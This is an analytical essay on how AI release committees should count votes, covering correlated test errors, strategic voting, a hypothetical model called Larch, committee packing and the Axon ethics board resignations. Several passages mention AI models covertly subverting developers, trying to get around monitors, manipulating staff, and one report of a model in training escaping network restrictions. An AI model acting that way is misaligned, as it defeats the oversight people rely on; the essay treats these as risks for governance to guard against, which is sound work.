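### When the tests mislead everyone

The calculations so far assume that members make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that misleading tests make the members judge 10 percent of unsafe models as if they were safe. Under the six-vote rule, the committee approves 91.4 percent of these models and 2.5 percent of the other unsafe ones. The overall rate of false approval is 0.1 × 91.4 + 0.9 × 2.5, or 11.4 percent. That is more than four times the rate without shared error, and higher than the 9.9 percent for a simple majority with independent mistakes.

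Requiring a seventh vote lowers the false approval rate only to 7.8 percent, whereas without shared error the same change cut it by a factor of almost six. Members cannot distinguish unsafe models with misleading tests from safe models, so under a stricter rule they refuse both at the same rate. At seven votes, about 95 percent of the remaining false approvals come from the misleading tests.

Improving the tests works better than requiring a seventh vote. If the developer halves the share of unsafe models that mislead the committee, from 10 percent to 5 percent, the six-vote rule approves 7.0 percent of unsafe models. This is fewer than the seven-vote rule approves with the original tests, and the committee still approves 91.4 percent of safe models, compared with 73.8 percent under the seven-vote rule.

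*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains why extra voters cannot solve this problem. In Condorcet's model, the truth affects each juror's vote directly, as if each had looked at the crime scene from a different angle. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence, which in turn affects the votes. Jurors can interpret the evidence independently, but they all interpret the same evidence, so an innocent person's hair blown to the crime scene by the wind may mislead them all.

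Their model therefore separates the ideal vote from the correct vote. The ideal vote is the one that a perfect reader of the evidence would cast, and it is wrong when the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to cast the ideal vote, but its chance of being correct approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Earlier models in which jurors followed opinion leaders usually implied that a large enough jury would still find the truth, but that it would take more jurors.

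The same limit applies to a unanimous vote. Dietrich and List show that if the evidence is not good enough, even ten million jurors who all vote guilty may fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In the committee example, with a 10 percent prior risk and tests that mislead members about 10 percent of unsafe models, a 9–0 vote for release still leaves a 1.1 percent chance that the model is unsafe. If a false approval is 100 times as harmful as a false refusal, release makes sense only when that chance is below 1 in 101, or about 0.99 percent. The committee should therefore refuse every model, however its members vote. If the tests misled members about only 5 percent of unsafe models, a threshold of seven votes would again be the best rule.

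The limit is less severe if members have some evidence of their own. A security engineer who has tried to break the safeguards herself may notice something missing from the report. Developers can give members such evidence by assigning them separate tests, or by having two teams test the same danger with different methods, and either helps much more than adding a tenth reader of the same report.

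### Why unanimity can backfire

The calculations above also assume that members vote according to their own impressions. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) instead considers jurors who vote strategically, taking into account when their votes would change the verdict. It finds that requiring unanimity to convict can make both kinds of error likely, and that a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

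A member of the release committee could reason in the same way. Suppose approval requires all nine votes and a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal. One member thinks the model looks unsafe. If anyone else votes no, the committee refuses the model whatever she does, so her vote matters only if the other eight vote yes. If those eight are voting honestly, they must all have found the model reassuring. Eight reassuring impressions and one worrying one are 731 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, far above the ratio of 11.1 needed to justify release. She concludes that her impression is probably mistaken and votes yes.

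But every member can make this argument, and if they all did, a unanimous yes would give no information about whether the model is safe. In equilibrium, where no member gains by changing strategy alone, members who find the model reassuring always vote yes, and members who are worried vote yes about 36 percent of the time. The committee then approves 29.1 percent of safe models and 0.47 percent of unsafe ones, more than 200 times the 0.002 percent of unsafe models it would approve under honest voting.

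A seven-vote rule would have been better on both counts, approving 0.43 percent of unsafe models and 73.8 percent of safe ones. It also gives members no reason to vote against their impressions. Under this rule, a member's vote changes the outcome only when exactly six of the other eight members have voted yes. If she is worried, there are then six reassuring impressions and three worrying ones, which is not enough to justify release, so she should vote no. If she is reassured, the split is seven to two, which is enough, so she should vote yes.

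The threshold can also be too low for honest voting. Under a six-vote rule with the same stakes, the vote of a member who thinks the model looks safe matters only when it would make the count six to three. Six votes are not enough evidence for release at these stakes, so she has a reason to vote no. Members who vote strategically therefore partly correct a threshold that is too high or too low, but outsiders then learn less about their real views from the tally.

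In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people a jury-like task under either majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information indicated innocence. The theory of strategic voting explained individual behaviour well, but the groups' decisions did not fully match it.

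A release committee would probably be less strategic than this in some ways. Its members see one another regularly and may have to defend their votes, and a worried biologist might find it absurd to vote yes on the grounds that her vote matters only if her colleagues are reassured. But a member who knows that eight colleagues are happy with the model may still follow a milder version of this reasoning and decide that she has probably missed something.

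### Discussion before the vote

The main reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer is that real juries talk before they vote. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added a straw poll to their kind of model. Members cast a private, nonbinding vote, see the total, and then cast their final vote. If they want sufficiently similar things, they have no reason to mislead one another in the straw poll, and they can all use the combined information in the final vote. Coughlan also considered mistrials, in which a jury that cannot agree leaves the case open for another trial. For each change, he found conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and he defended unanimity on that basis.

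In the committee example, nine members who share their impressions can count how many of them found the model reassuring. If they all regard a false approval as 100 times as bad as a false refusal, they will agree to release the model only if at least seven did. All nine then vote the same way, so the committee approves 0.4 percent of unsafe models and 73.8 percent of safe ones whether its rules require five votes, eight or all nine.

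Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, proved a much more general version of this result. They allowed any form of discussion and any mixture of preferences, and found that all the rules between the two extremes of unanimity have the same set of equilibrium outcomes. This is because members can settle on a decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. Under a six-vote rule, nobody can then change the result by switching only their own vote, so nobody has a reason to. Unanimity allows fewer outcomes because a single member can change the result.

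The choice between six and seven votes can still matter in practice, because Gerardi and Yariv compare the outcomes that each rule makes possible, and two committees with different rules could settle on different outcomes. In their equilibria, a member may also have to vote for the option she likes least, which she does because her vote will not change the result. They show that this can be reasonable if no member is a partisan who wants one option whatever the evidence, such as someone determined to ship the product no matter what.

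Discussion also becomes less honest when members want different things. Suppose eight members put the cost ratio at 100 and one puts it at 1,000. If exactly seven of the nine impressions are reassuring, the eight want to release the model and the ninth does not. If her own impression is one of the seven, she can stop the release by claiming to be worried, which lowers the reported count to six. Colleagues who suspect this may discount her concerns even when she is sincere.

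Committee members do not necessarily share more information under a stricter voting rule. Gerardi and Yariv report that Austen-Smith and Feddersen modelled three-member committees with differing preferences and found that members shared more information and made fewer mistakes under majority rule than under unanimity. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had believed. Gerardi and Yariv also note that participants in an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues revealed some of their private information during deliberation, but less than Coughlan's model predicted.

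Discussion can also make the members' mistakes less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that there is a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. A member who hears the biologist's analysis will probably judge the model better, but will also repeat any mistake in it. A release committee could reduce this problem by having each member write down a private judgement before the discussion starts. The chair could then see whether eight members had separately found the model safe, or whether the first to speak had persuaded the other seven.

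## How a release would pass through the committee

A developer that wanted a voting committee would need a written charter that sets out which models the committee reviews, what its members read, what question they answer, and what follows from the vote. Two published proposals describe much of this procedure, but neither settles how to count the votes, which can determine whether a model is released.

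### Two published designs

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes two bodies to control a company's internal use of its own models. An internal deployment team of technical and governance staff tests the model, applies safeguards and writes up the results. An overseeing board can ask for more tests or consult outside experts before it decides whether employees may use the model. If the board approves, it writes a policy on who may use the model and for what purpose before the team opens access. The team then continues testing, and the board checks that staff follow the policy.

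Apollo prefers outside experts to employees on the board because employees have more conflicts of interest, and it suggests government officials for models that affect national security. A company could run the same procedure with a staff committee. But the proposal does not specify the board's size or voting rule, so it would be unclear whether a five-to-four vote in favor counted as approval.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls for supermajority voting in a single US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to stop the project at set checkpoints: before pretraining, after it, before internal deployment, and before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, technical teams would present a safety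 case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. A simple majority would be enough for reversible decisions, such as approving a new test method.

She limits the board to technical safety, partly to avoid concentrating power, and leaves strategy towards rival countries to others. She concedes the line between the two is not sharp, because worry about a rival can change how much risk people will tolerate. A company committee would have the same difficulty with commercial rivals.

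Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify what share of votes counts as a supermajority or how to treat absences, abstentions and deadlock. The exact share might hardly matter on a small board. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. On a board of five, two thirds and three quarters both require four votes.

### From trigger to safety case

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Larch and has a nine-member committee whose charter requires six votes. This hypothetical charter fills in what the two proposals leave out.

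The committee needs a trigger for reviewing Larch. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) grows by a set factor. By her account, the factor that triggered new tests was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. A sixteenfold increase would therefore have triggered four rounds of testing at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

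Larch's charter uses all three triggers and adds a fourth, any new tool or permission, because engineers can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, for example by letting it browse the web and run code. Any two committee members can also require a review of a model. Otherwise, management could avoid a review of Larch by classifying it as a minor update.

The team that built Larch writes the safety case, and a second team with a different manager writes its own estimate of the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar split. She draws on a 1983 National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, which warned against blurring the distinction between measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it. The council did not recommend separate staff, because the two groups might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify separate teams. Under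 Apollo's design, one team tests the model, applies the safeguards and reports on both. That saves time, but the board then mostly reads people's assessments of their own work.

Members of Larch's committee receive the file ten working days before they meet. They send questions by the third day, and the people who wrote the file answer by the seventh. Ten days is a guess, but the period has to be long enough for a member to order at least one new test. Otherwise, members can check little more than whether the argument is consistent. Meanwhile, the engineers have to stop changing Larch, or the committee will approve a version that no longer exists. If they retrain the model or alter a safeguard, the ten days start again.

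The team may be unable to write a convincing safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this may happen with very advanced models and accepts that pauses would follow. Larch's charter would also lead to a pause, because the committee cannot vote without a finished case.

### The question on the ballot

Suppose the committee votes on the question "Should we launch Larch?" Seven members vote yes, and the release passes. Two of the seven think the risk is too high but vote yes because they expect a rival to release something similar within weeks. If the question had been "Is the residual risk acceptable for this use?", those two would have voted no, and Larch would have fallen one vote short.

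If members vote on the launch question, each can privately trade safety against revenue and competition, and nobody can tell from the tally who did. The risk question keeps them to the subject they are there to judge. Executives still decide whether a launch is worthwhile, so a yes from the committee permits a release but doesn't require it. The question includes the words "for this use" because a member might accept Larch for vetted security firms but reject it for the public.

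The committee still needs a standard for "acceptable" risk. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set limits, and she cites the American nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designs to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers have no comparable engineering data, so a committee with a numerical limit might be voting on guesses. Even so, if a member puts the chance of a disaster below one in a thousand, colleagues can ask her to defend that specific claim.

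The wording also determines who bears the burden of proof, so the same opinions can lead to different outcomes. Suppose three members are convinced Larch is safe enough, two are convinced it is not, and four find the evidence inconclusive. If the ballot asks whether the team has shown that the risk is acceptable, only three vote yes and the release fails. If it asks whether anyone has shown that the risk is unacceptable, only two vote yes, and a company that treats the failed vote as clearance will release the model.

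A committee might think it more rigorous to vote on each claim in the safety case. The claims that Apollo is assessing at OpenAI, to complement the company's own safety cases, give an idea of what members would face. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four of them, all about subversion, or a model covertly working against its developer:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
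- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Suppose the case for Larch needs all four claims to be true. Eight of the nine members each reject one claim, two members per claim, and the ninth accepts all four. Every claim then passes by seven votes to two, which would satisfy even a three-quarters rule, yet only one member believes the whole case. The committee should therefore discuss the claims separately but vote on the conclusion.

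### One vote at the end, or four along the way

The committee votes on Larch four times: before large-scale training, internal deployment, limited access for selected customers, and general release. If members voted only at the end, employees might already have used Larch for months, and thieves would have had just as long to steal its weights. The company would also have spent its training budget and perhaps promised customers a release date. A member who voted no then would be asking her employer to write off far more than if she had objected before training.

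Different safeguards are also needed at different stages. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong security controls during development, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A committee could vote on these at three separate meetings, because the plan for protecting the weights has to be ready before the weights exist, and the final misuse filters cannot be tested until engineers have built them.

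Staged votes let members demand evidence that only an earlier stage can provide. For example, they could approve three months of internal use and, before considering a release to customers, ask to see how often Larch tried to get around its monitors in that time.

The drawback of holding four votes is that a safe model has more chances to be rejected. If each vote passed 91.4 percent of safe models and the votes were independent, only about 70 percent would pass all four. The real figure would probably be higher, because the same nine people would judge the same model each time. Managers might also cite each approval as a reason to grant the next. The charter can counter this by requiring a new safety case at every stage.

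### Two thirds of what?

When the committee votes on general release, one member is ill and another abstains. The other seven vote five to two in favour. Whether Larch is released depends on whether the company calculates the supermajority from the votes cast, the members present, or all nine members.

| Two thirds of | People counted | Votes needed | Result with five in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
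| Votes for or against | 7 | 5 | Approved |
| Members present | 8 | 6 | Refused |
| All seats | 9 | 6 | Refused |

If only votes for or against count, an abstention can help the release. Had the abstaining member voted no, there would have been five votes in favour out of eight, which is less than two thirds. A member who abstained to avoid annoying an executive would therefore have let the model through. Larch's charter instead counts all seats, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. A member who misses the vote through illness then also counts against the release, but remote voting solves most of that problem.

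A company that counts only votes for or against needs a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. A quorum may still be weak protection. With a quorum of five, four members could approve Larch, and one could approve it alone if the other four attended but abstained.

Counting all seats makes a quorum less important, because approval takes six votes however many members attend. A high quorum can create a second veto. If seven members had to attend, three opponents could prevent a vote by staying away, although defeating the release by voting no would take four. With a quorum of six, preventing a vote would also take four members.

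Random absences do little harm to accuracy. If each member approves 30 percent of unsafe models, a committee of seven that needs five votes approves 2.9 percent of them, compared with 2.5 percent for a committee of nine that needs six. Absences are more dangerous when somebody arranges them, for example by scheduling the meeting for the week when both biologists are away.

Recusal, in which a member steps aside because of a conflict of interest, raises a similar problem. A member who led Larch's training or whose bonus depends on the launch should not vote on its release. If three members step aside and approval still takes six votes, the remaining six must be unanimous. If approval instead takes two thirds of the remaining members, four people can release the model, which is fewer than half the full committee.

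Larch's charter avoids both results by naming alternates in advance, so that nine people can always vote. Members declare conflicts when the file arrives, which gives the alternates the full ten days to read it. The other members decide whether someone has to step aside, because the chief executive could use that power to remove critics by calling them biased.

### Conditions, deadlock and second thoughts

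A committee that can only say yes or no will refuse some releases that it would have accepted with changes. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend approving deployment, but it can also request further evaluation or stronger protections. A voting committee could have the same options, but it would need a set order for voting on them.

Under the charter, members first settle the conditions of a release by simple majority and then vote on the whole package, which needs six of the nine votes. Suppose four members want a general release of Larch, two would accept a release only to vetted customers, and three oppose any release. A general release would get four votes and fail. The two who want the restriction and the three opponents can add it by five votes to four. If the four who wanted a general release prefer a limited one to none, the package then passes by six votes to three.

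Conditions on an approval have to be specific. If the committee approves a release "once the filters are better", the launch team will decide when they are good enough. The committee could instead allow access for up to 200 vetted security firms for 60 days, once the filters block 99 percent of a fixed set of attacks. Someone outside the launch team should check the result, and the approval should lapse if the team misses the target.

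If no package gets six votes, Larch stays at its current stage. The charter allows another vote only if there is new evidence or the proposed use is narrower, because management could otherwise keep calling votes until an opponent gave in. Members can ask each opponent what test result would change her vote, and then order that test. If no result would, the disagreement is probably about how much risk to take, and further testing won't settle it.

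New evidence can also undermine an approval. In August, OpenAI assessed that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and in September the company found that it had. A committee that had approved some use of Astra in early August would have needed to vote again within weeks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends defining incidents to include anything that invalidates a model's safety case or weakens one of its claims. A committee could hold a new vote after any such incident, so even a flaw in a test could bring the model back for review.

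The company must also decide whether the second vote follows an approval rule or a blocking rule. Suppose the committee approved Larch by seven to two, but three supporters change their minds after learning of a flaw in the tests. With four votes for and five against, Larch would stay available under a rule that requires six votes to block it, but not under one that requires six votes to approve it.

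Hastings-Woodhouse is stricter about training, since a supermajority of her board would have to approve resuming it after a pause. The same rule has greater drawbacks for a product on the market, where customers may rely on the model and suddenly withdrawing it could itself do harm. Larch's charter softens the rule by letting the company move customers back to the previous approved model.

### When there is no time to vote

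The charter can let staff stop an activity without a vote, which covers much of the urgent work for which ten days of reading would be too slow. OpenAI already works this way. Its teams should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company has also built a control system that stops further model outputs in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November.

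Hastings-Woodhouse would extend this power to junior staff. Any member of a technical team could halt a training run through a designated contact, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and if they could not resolve the concern, the board would decide whether to resume training.

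Stopping work before a review has drawbacks. After a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions on September 20, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's earlier security changes had already caused significant expense and delay, with staff assessing workloads one at a time before they could resume. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used for the model activity it covers. Halts can also interrupt safety research, which OpenAI moved to secure systems before other work. A disgruntled employee could also abuse the power to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause but not order one, but a fast-moving danger could cause harm before anyone reviews the request.

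Urgent changes are harder to handle than urgent stops. Suppose attackers find a way around Larch's filters and engineers have a fix within two hours. If the fix only restricts what Larch will do, the charter lets the engineers install it and tell the committee afterwards. But some fixes change the model itself, and a company in a hurry could describe an upgrade as a security fix.

Three on-call members can approve these changes for 72 hours. If the full committee does not confirm the approval by then, the company has to take the affected feature offline, since restoring the old version would bring back the flaw. OpenAI set some precedent for a faster route in its first framework, from December 2023, by making its advisory group responsible for a fast-track process for emergencies.

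A three-person panel is a poor substitute for nine people. If its members are as reliable as those in the earlier calculations and must agree unanimously, the panel approves only 2.7 percent of unsafe changes but rejects nearly half of the safe ones. If two votes are enough, it approves eight times as many unsafe changes.

Sometimes the release itself is urgent. Attackers may already have a model as capable as Larch, and every week of review leaves defenders without one. The committee could vote first on access for a small group of defenders, with a shorter file and a shorter reading period because fewer people would have the model. Hospitals and small firms outside that group would still have to wait, and some of them might be the easiest targets.

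## Whether members can vote against their employer

A committee can refuse a release only if enough members are willing to vote no, and staff members owe their jobs to the company that wants to launch the model. Management may choose the members, set their pay, run the tests they rely on and decide whom they work for next. A supermajority rule gives some protection, because four firm opponents on a committee of nine can stop a release that needs six votes, but it gives much less if management can choose all nine members.

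Modest pressure on members can undo the benefit of a supermajority rule, even if the membership never changes. In the earlier calculations, each member approved 30 percent of unsafe models, and a committee that needed six votes out of nine approved 2.5 percent. If members who would otherwise vote no give in to pressure one time in five, each member approves 44 percent of unsafe models and the committee approves 15.1 percent. A committee that needed only a simple majority, but whose members voted as they thought, would approve 9.9 percent.

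### Employees or outsiders

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, covers many of the choices that affect independence. It defines an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. One task it considers for such a board is overseeing model releases, so much of its analysis also applies to a release committee.

The guide distinguishes internal boards, whose members are employees, from external boards, which are separate legal entities under contract to the company. Employees can get information more easily and understand how the company works. But senior management can disband an internal board, and its members have less protection if they argue for something unpopular. They may also find it hard to speak openly about a risk when reducing it would cost the company money.

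An external board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions legally binding, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to this because they would lose power. Even with a contract, a company that ignores the board's decision may only have to pay damages. Schuett and colleagues think it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A staff committee's veto therefore depends mainly on company rules and the embarrassment of breaking them.

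They also discuss how large a majority a decision should require, including a two-thirds rule, and warn that too high a requirement could bias a board towards inaction. This is mainly a danger for an advisory board that needs a supermajority to issue a warning, because the company can proceed if the board does nothing. Even a committee with a binding vote should probably need fewer votes to order another test than to approve a release.

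### Packing the committee

Suppose the nine members vote five to four to release Larch, the hypothetical model from the previous section. A two-thirds rule requires six votes, so the release is blocked. Management then enlarges the committee to twelve and appoints three people who will vote for any release. The next vote is eight to four, exactly two thirds, and the release is approved even though none of the original nine members changed their vote.

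Management could also remove opponents and leave their seats empty, or replace them with supporters. The table shows the smallest change that would turn the original five-to-four vote into an approval if the required supermajority is a share of current members.

| Required share | Supporters to add | Opponents to remove | Opponents to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 7 | 3 | 2 |
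| Unanimity | Impossible | 4 | 4 |

Enlarging the committee to outvote opponents is harder under a stricter rule, because each firm opponent takes two supporters to outvote under a two-thirds rule and three under a three-quarters rule. But under the two-thirds rule, replacing a single opponent is enough to release Larch. Control over the existing seats is therefore a greater threat than the power to add new ones.

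The wording of the charter can make packing easier. If it requires "six votes" but does not fix the size of the committee, management can add one supporter, and Larch passes by six votes to four. If it requires two thirds of current members, management can remove two opponents and win by five votes to two. A charter that specifies nine seats and six votes prevents both, though management could still replace an opponent with a supporter.

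Packing also makes the committee less accurate. If three of twelve members always vote yes and approval takes eight votes, the committee approves a model whenever at least five of the original nine members support it. In the earlier example, it would approve 9.9 percent of unsafe models, the same share as the original committee would approve by simple majority. Twelve independent members under the same rule would approve only 0.9 percent. An outsider reading the charter would see only a larger committee with the same two-thirds requirement.

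Even if only one of the nine members always votes yes, the committee approves 5.8 percent of unsafe models under the six-vote rule instead of 2.5 percent. With two such members, it approves 12.6 percent.

### Who appoints and removes members

Schuett and colleagues say that a company's directors could appoint a board's first members, or set up a formation committee to do it. They favour letting the board choose later members itself, because the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. Objections to the first appointments can also lead to a board's closure. Google shut down its external advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members.

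If a release committee chose its own members and required six votes for each appointment, four members could block an attempt to pack it. But they could also refuse every candidate and leave a seat empty. If approval still took six votes, a release would then need six of the remaining eight members. The charter could avoid this by keeping a departing member in place until the committee agreed on a successor.

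If the committee chose its own members, a group that agreed about risk could also keep choosing people who shared its view. The directors could appoint some members instead, but the directors may not be fully independent of the chief executive either.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. They would not allow removal over a member's substantive decisions. These rules would protect an employee's seat on the committee better than her job. Her manager could still give her a poor review or move her to a less interesting project, and she would struggle to prove that her vote was the reason.

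### Salaries and shares

Staff at AI companies often own shares in their employer, so they have a personal stake in a release. Suppose a member holds $2 million in shares, and a successful release would raise their value by 5 percent. She gains $100,000 if the release goes well and can lose at most $2 million if it goes badly. Counting only her own money, she should support the release as long as the chance of a disaster that wipes out the company is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent.

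The public may need much more caution. At the 100-to-1 ratio of harms used earlier, the limit was 1 in 101. The member's shares give her some reason to avoid a disaster, but her loss on them can't exceed their value, while the harm to other people may be far greater.

Members with a financial interest cannot all step aside from the vote if every employee owns shares. The company could instead pay committee members in cash during their terms, or let them exchange their shares for a payment whose value does not depend on the next launch. Someone other than their usual managers could set their pay. These measures would be expensive, and a researcher who expected the share price to rise tenfold might refuse to join the committee.

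Employees receive some shares only if they stay for several years, so a member who fears dismissal may also be risking several years' earnings with one vote. The charter could give her these shares immediately if the company dismissed her within, say, two years of a refusal, unless an outside arbitrator found serious misconduct. This would not protect her chances of promotion.

### Who controls the evidence

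Management can influence a vote without approaching any member if it controls the evidence. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or misrepresent information, deliver it late, or bury the important parts in long documents, and that it may do some of this unintentionally. They recommend that a board combine several sources and build relationships with trusted employees, while remembering that management's reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to provide the most objective information.

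One advantage of an internal committee is that an engineer on it can ask a colleague over lunch whether a test really worked, while an outsider may not know the test exists. But the colleague also has a manager, and may be careful about what she tells someone who could block the launch.

Management can also reorganise the people who produce the evidence without changing the committee's seats or voting rule. OpenAI, for example, reorganised its risk work in 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives a reasonable argument for placing that work in existing teams: a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on, while analysts who sit with engineers know the models better. It also points out that this leaves no single team with a full view of the risks.

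A separate budget would let the committee order its own tests. Schuett and colleagues argue that funding a board directly gives the company leverage over it, and they prefer an indirect arrangement like Meta's. Meta pays several years' money in advance into a trust that funds its Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions and has an annual budget of $20 million. A release committee could likewise receive two years' funding at once, so that refusing a release would not put the money for its next tests at risk.

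If the company controls access to the model, the committee needs not only money but also a guaranteed share of computing time and the right to test the version customers will use. Schuett and colleagues caution that outside checks can add little when the company has already commissioned similar ones, so the committee's budget would be best spent testing the same danger by a different method.

### Working with the people they refused

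A security specialist who votes against a release may soon need the launch team's help. If she serves on the committee part-time, most of her work and her next promotion depend on colleagues who wanted the release. Schuett and colleagues say that an internal board without legal power relies on good relationships with management, or with the directors if it takes an adversarial role. A member may therefore save her objections for the models she thinks are most dangerous, which is sensible as long as she identifies them correctly.

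Four members who vote no together are less exposed than a lone objector. But if a release needs six votes and exactly four members oppose it, management only has to change one mind, and it can truthfully tell each opponent that changing her vote would be enough to approve the release. A fifth opponent would make all of them less exposed.

Full-time members would not have to return to a product team after each vote, and they would have more time to examine complicated evidence. Schuett and colleagues expect full-time members to be hard to find, because the relevant expertise is scarce and qualified candidates usually have other commitments. A full-time member would also probably need another job at the company when her term ended, so she might still avoid offending a future manager.

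### Axon's ethics board

Members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of the Taser stun weapon, voted against a project the company wanted. Axon is not a frontier AI developer, and the board members were outsiders who could only advise. But the case is unusually well documented, and the members voted on a specific product.

Axon created the board in 2018 and chose its first members in consultation with some of them. The board ratified later additions. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, or at most $15,000 a year, according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Chief executive Rick Smith regularly attended the meetings. Axon promised to let the board discuss new police technology that might pose substantial ethical risks while the company was still considering it.

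The board helped persuade Axon not to put facial recognition on its body cameras. In 2021, Axon asked the board to consider a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. The main account of what followed is *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by nine former board members and the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school.

The board spent more than a year on the proposal and evaluated only the use it considered most compelling, as an alternative to guns when approaching an armed person would endanger officers. It designed a pilot programme with safeguards, including a lock that prevented firing until a supervisor confirmed that the use of force followed the law and local policy. In May 2022, it voted eight to four against going ahead even with those safeguards.

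The four supporters thought the pilot could reduce police killings and that the safeguards limited the harms enough. The eight opponents agreed it could save lives but doubted that police departments would follow the rules. They noted that the country has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and that officers dismissed by one often find work at another. Barry Friedman, who chaired the meeting, told The Record, in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*, that the members first gave their views in turn, then debated and voted.

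On June 2, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-equipped drones to stop school shootings. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated this use, and Axon told it about the plan only shortly before the announcement. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Friedman said he had begged Smith to consult the board first. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Smith defended the announcement, saying the drone could save lives and the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

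Nine of the twelve members resigned. Schuett and colleagues give the total as eleven, the board's size in 2019, but an eight-to-four vote requires twelve. The nine included Mecole Jordan-McBride, who had voted for the pilot, so the resignations were not simply a protest by the winning side. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine complained that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reported that Axon had paused the project by June 6.

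A different voting threshold would not have changed the outcome. Only four of the twelve members supported the pilot, so it would have failed under a simple majority or a two-thirds approval rule. The eight votes against it would have been enough even if blocking the pilot had required two thirds. The vote had no effect on the announcement because it was advisory and Axon announced a use that it had never put to the board. A binding vote on the pilot alone might still have left Axon free to announce that other use.

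The resignations achieved more than the vote, but only for a time. By January 2023, Smith was promoting the idea again, and in July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September, Axon told The Markup that the Taser drone was still at an early stage and that it had none for sale. Axon describes its replacement advisory council as independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on a limited number of products each year.

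Resigning might be a mistake for members with a binding vote. If release required two thirds of current members and two of Larch's four opponents left, the five supporters would have enough votes to release it. If the charter required six votes from nine seats, the release would still fail, but management might fill the empty seats with supporters. An employee who resigned would also lose far more than Axon's outside advisers, who stood to lose a modest fee.

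The former members could explain their decision publicly because Axon had already announced the drone. Their confidentiality agreements covered products the company had not disclosed. If Axon had quietly continued development, the members could have resigned but might have been unable to say why. Employees who vote against an unreleased AI model would probably face the same difficulty, except where whistleblower law protects them.

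### Whether the protections would work

Fixed terms would stop management from removing a member the day after a vote, but a chief executive who controlled appointments could still decline to reappoint members when their terms ended. With one-year terms, like those OpenAI's advisory group originally had, the chief executive could replace the whole committee within a year. If nine members served staggered three-year terms, three seats would still open each year, and replacing one opponent with a supporter could change the result of a five-to-four vote.

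Reappointment also gives members a reason to please whoever controls it. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. A single, longer term would remove that incentive, but the company would lose experienced members and keep poorly chosen ones for longer.

Outside members would add independence only if there were enough of them. If six of the nine members were employees, they could meet a two-thirds requirement and approve a release without any outsider's vote. Five employees would need at least one of the four outsiders to agree, though under a simple majority they could approve the release themselves. Adding three more employees would remove this protection, because eight employees would make up two-thirds of a committee of twelve.

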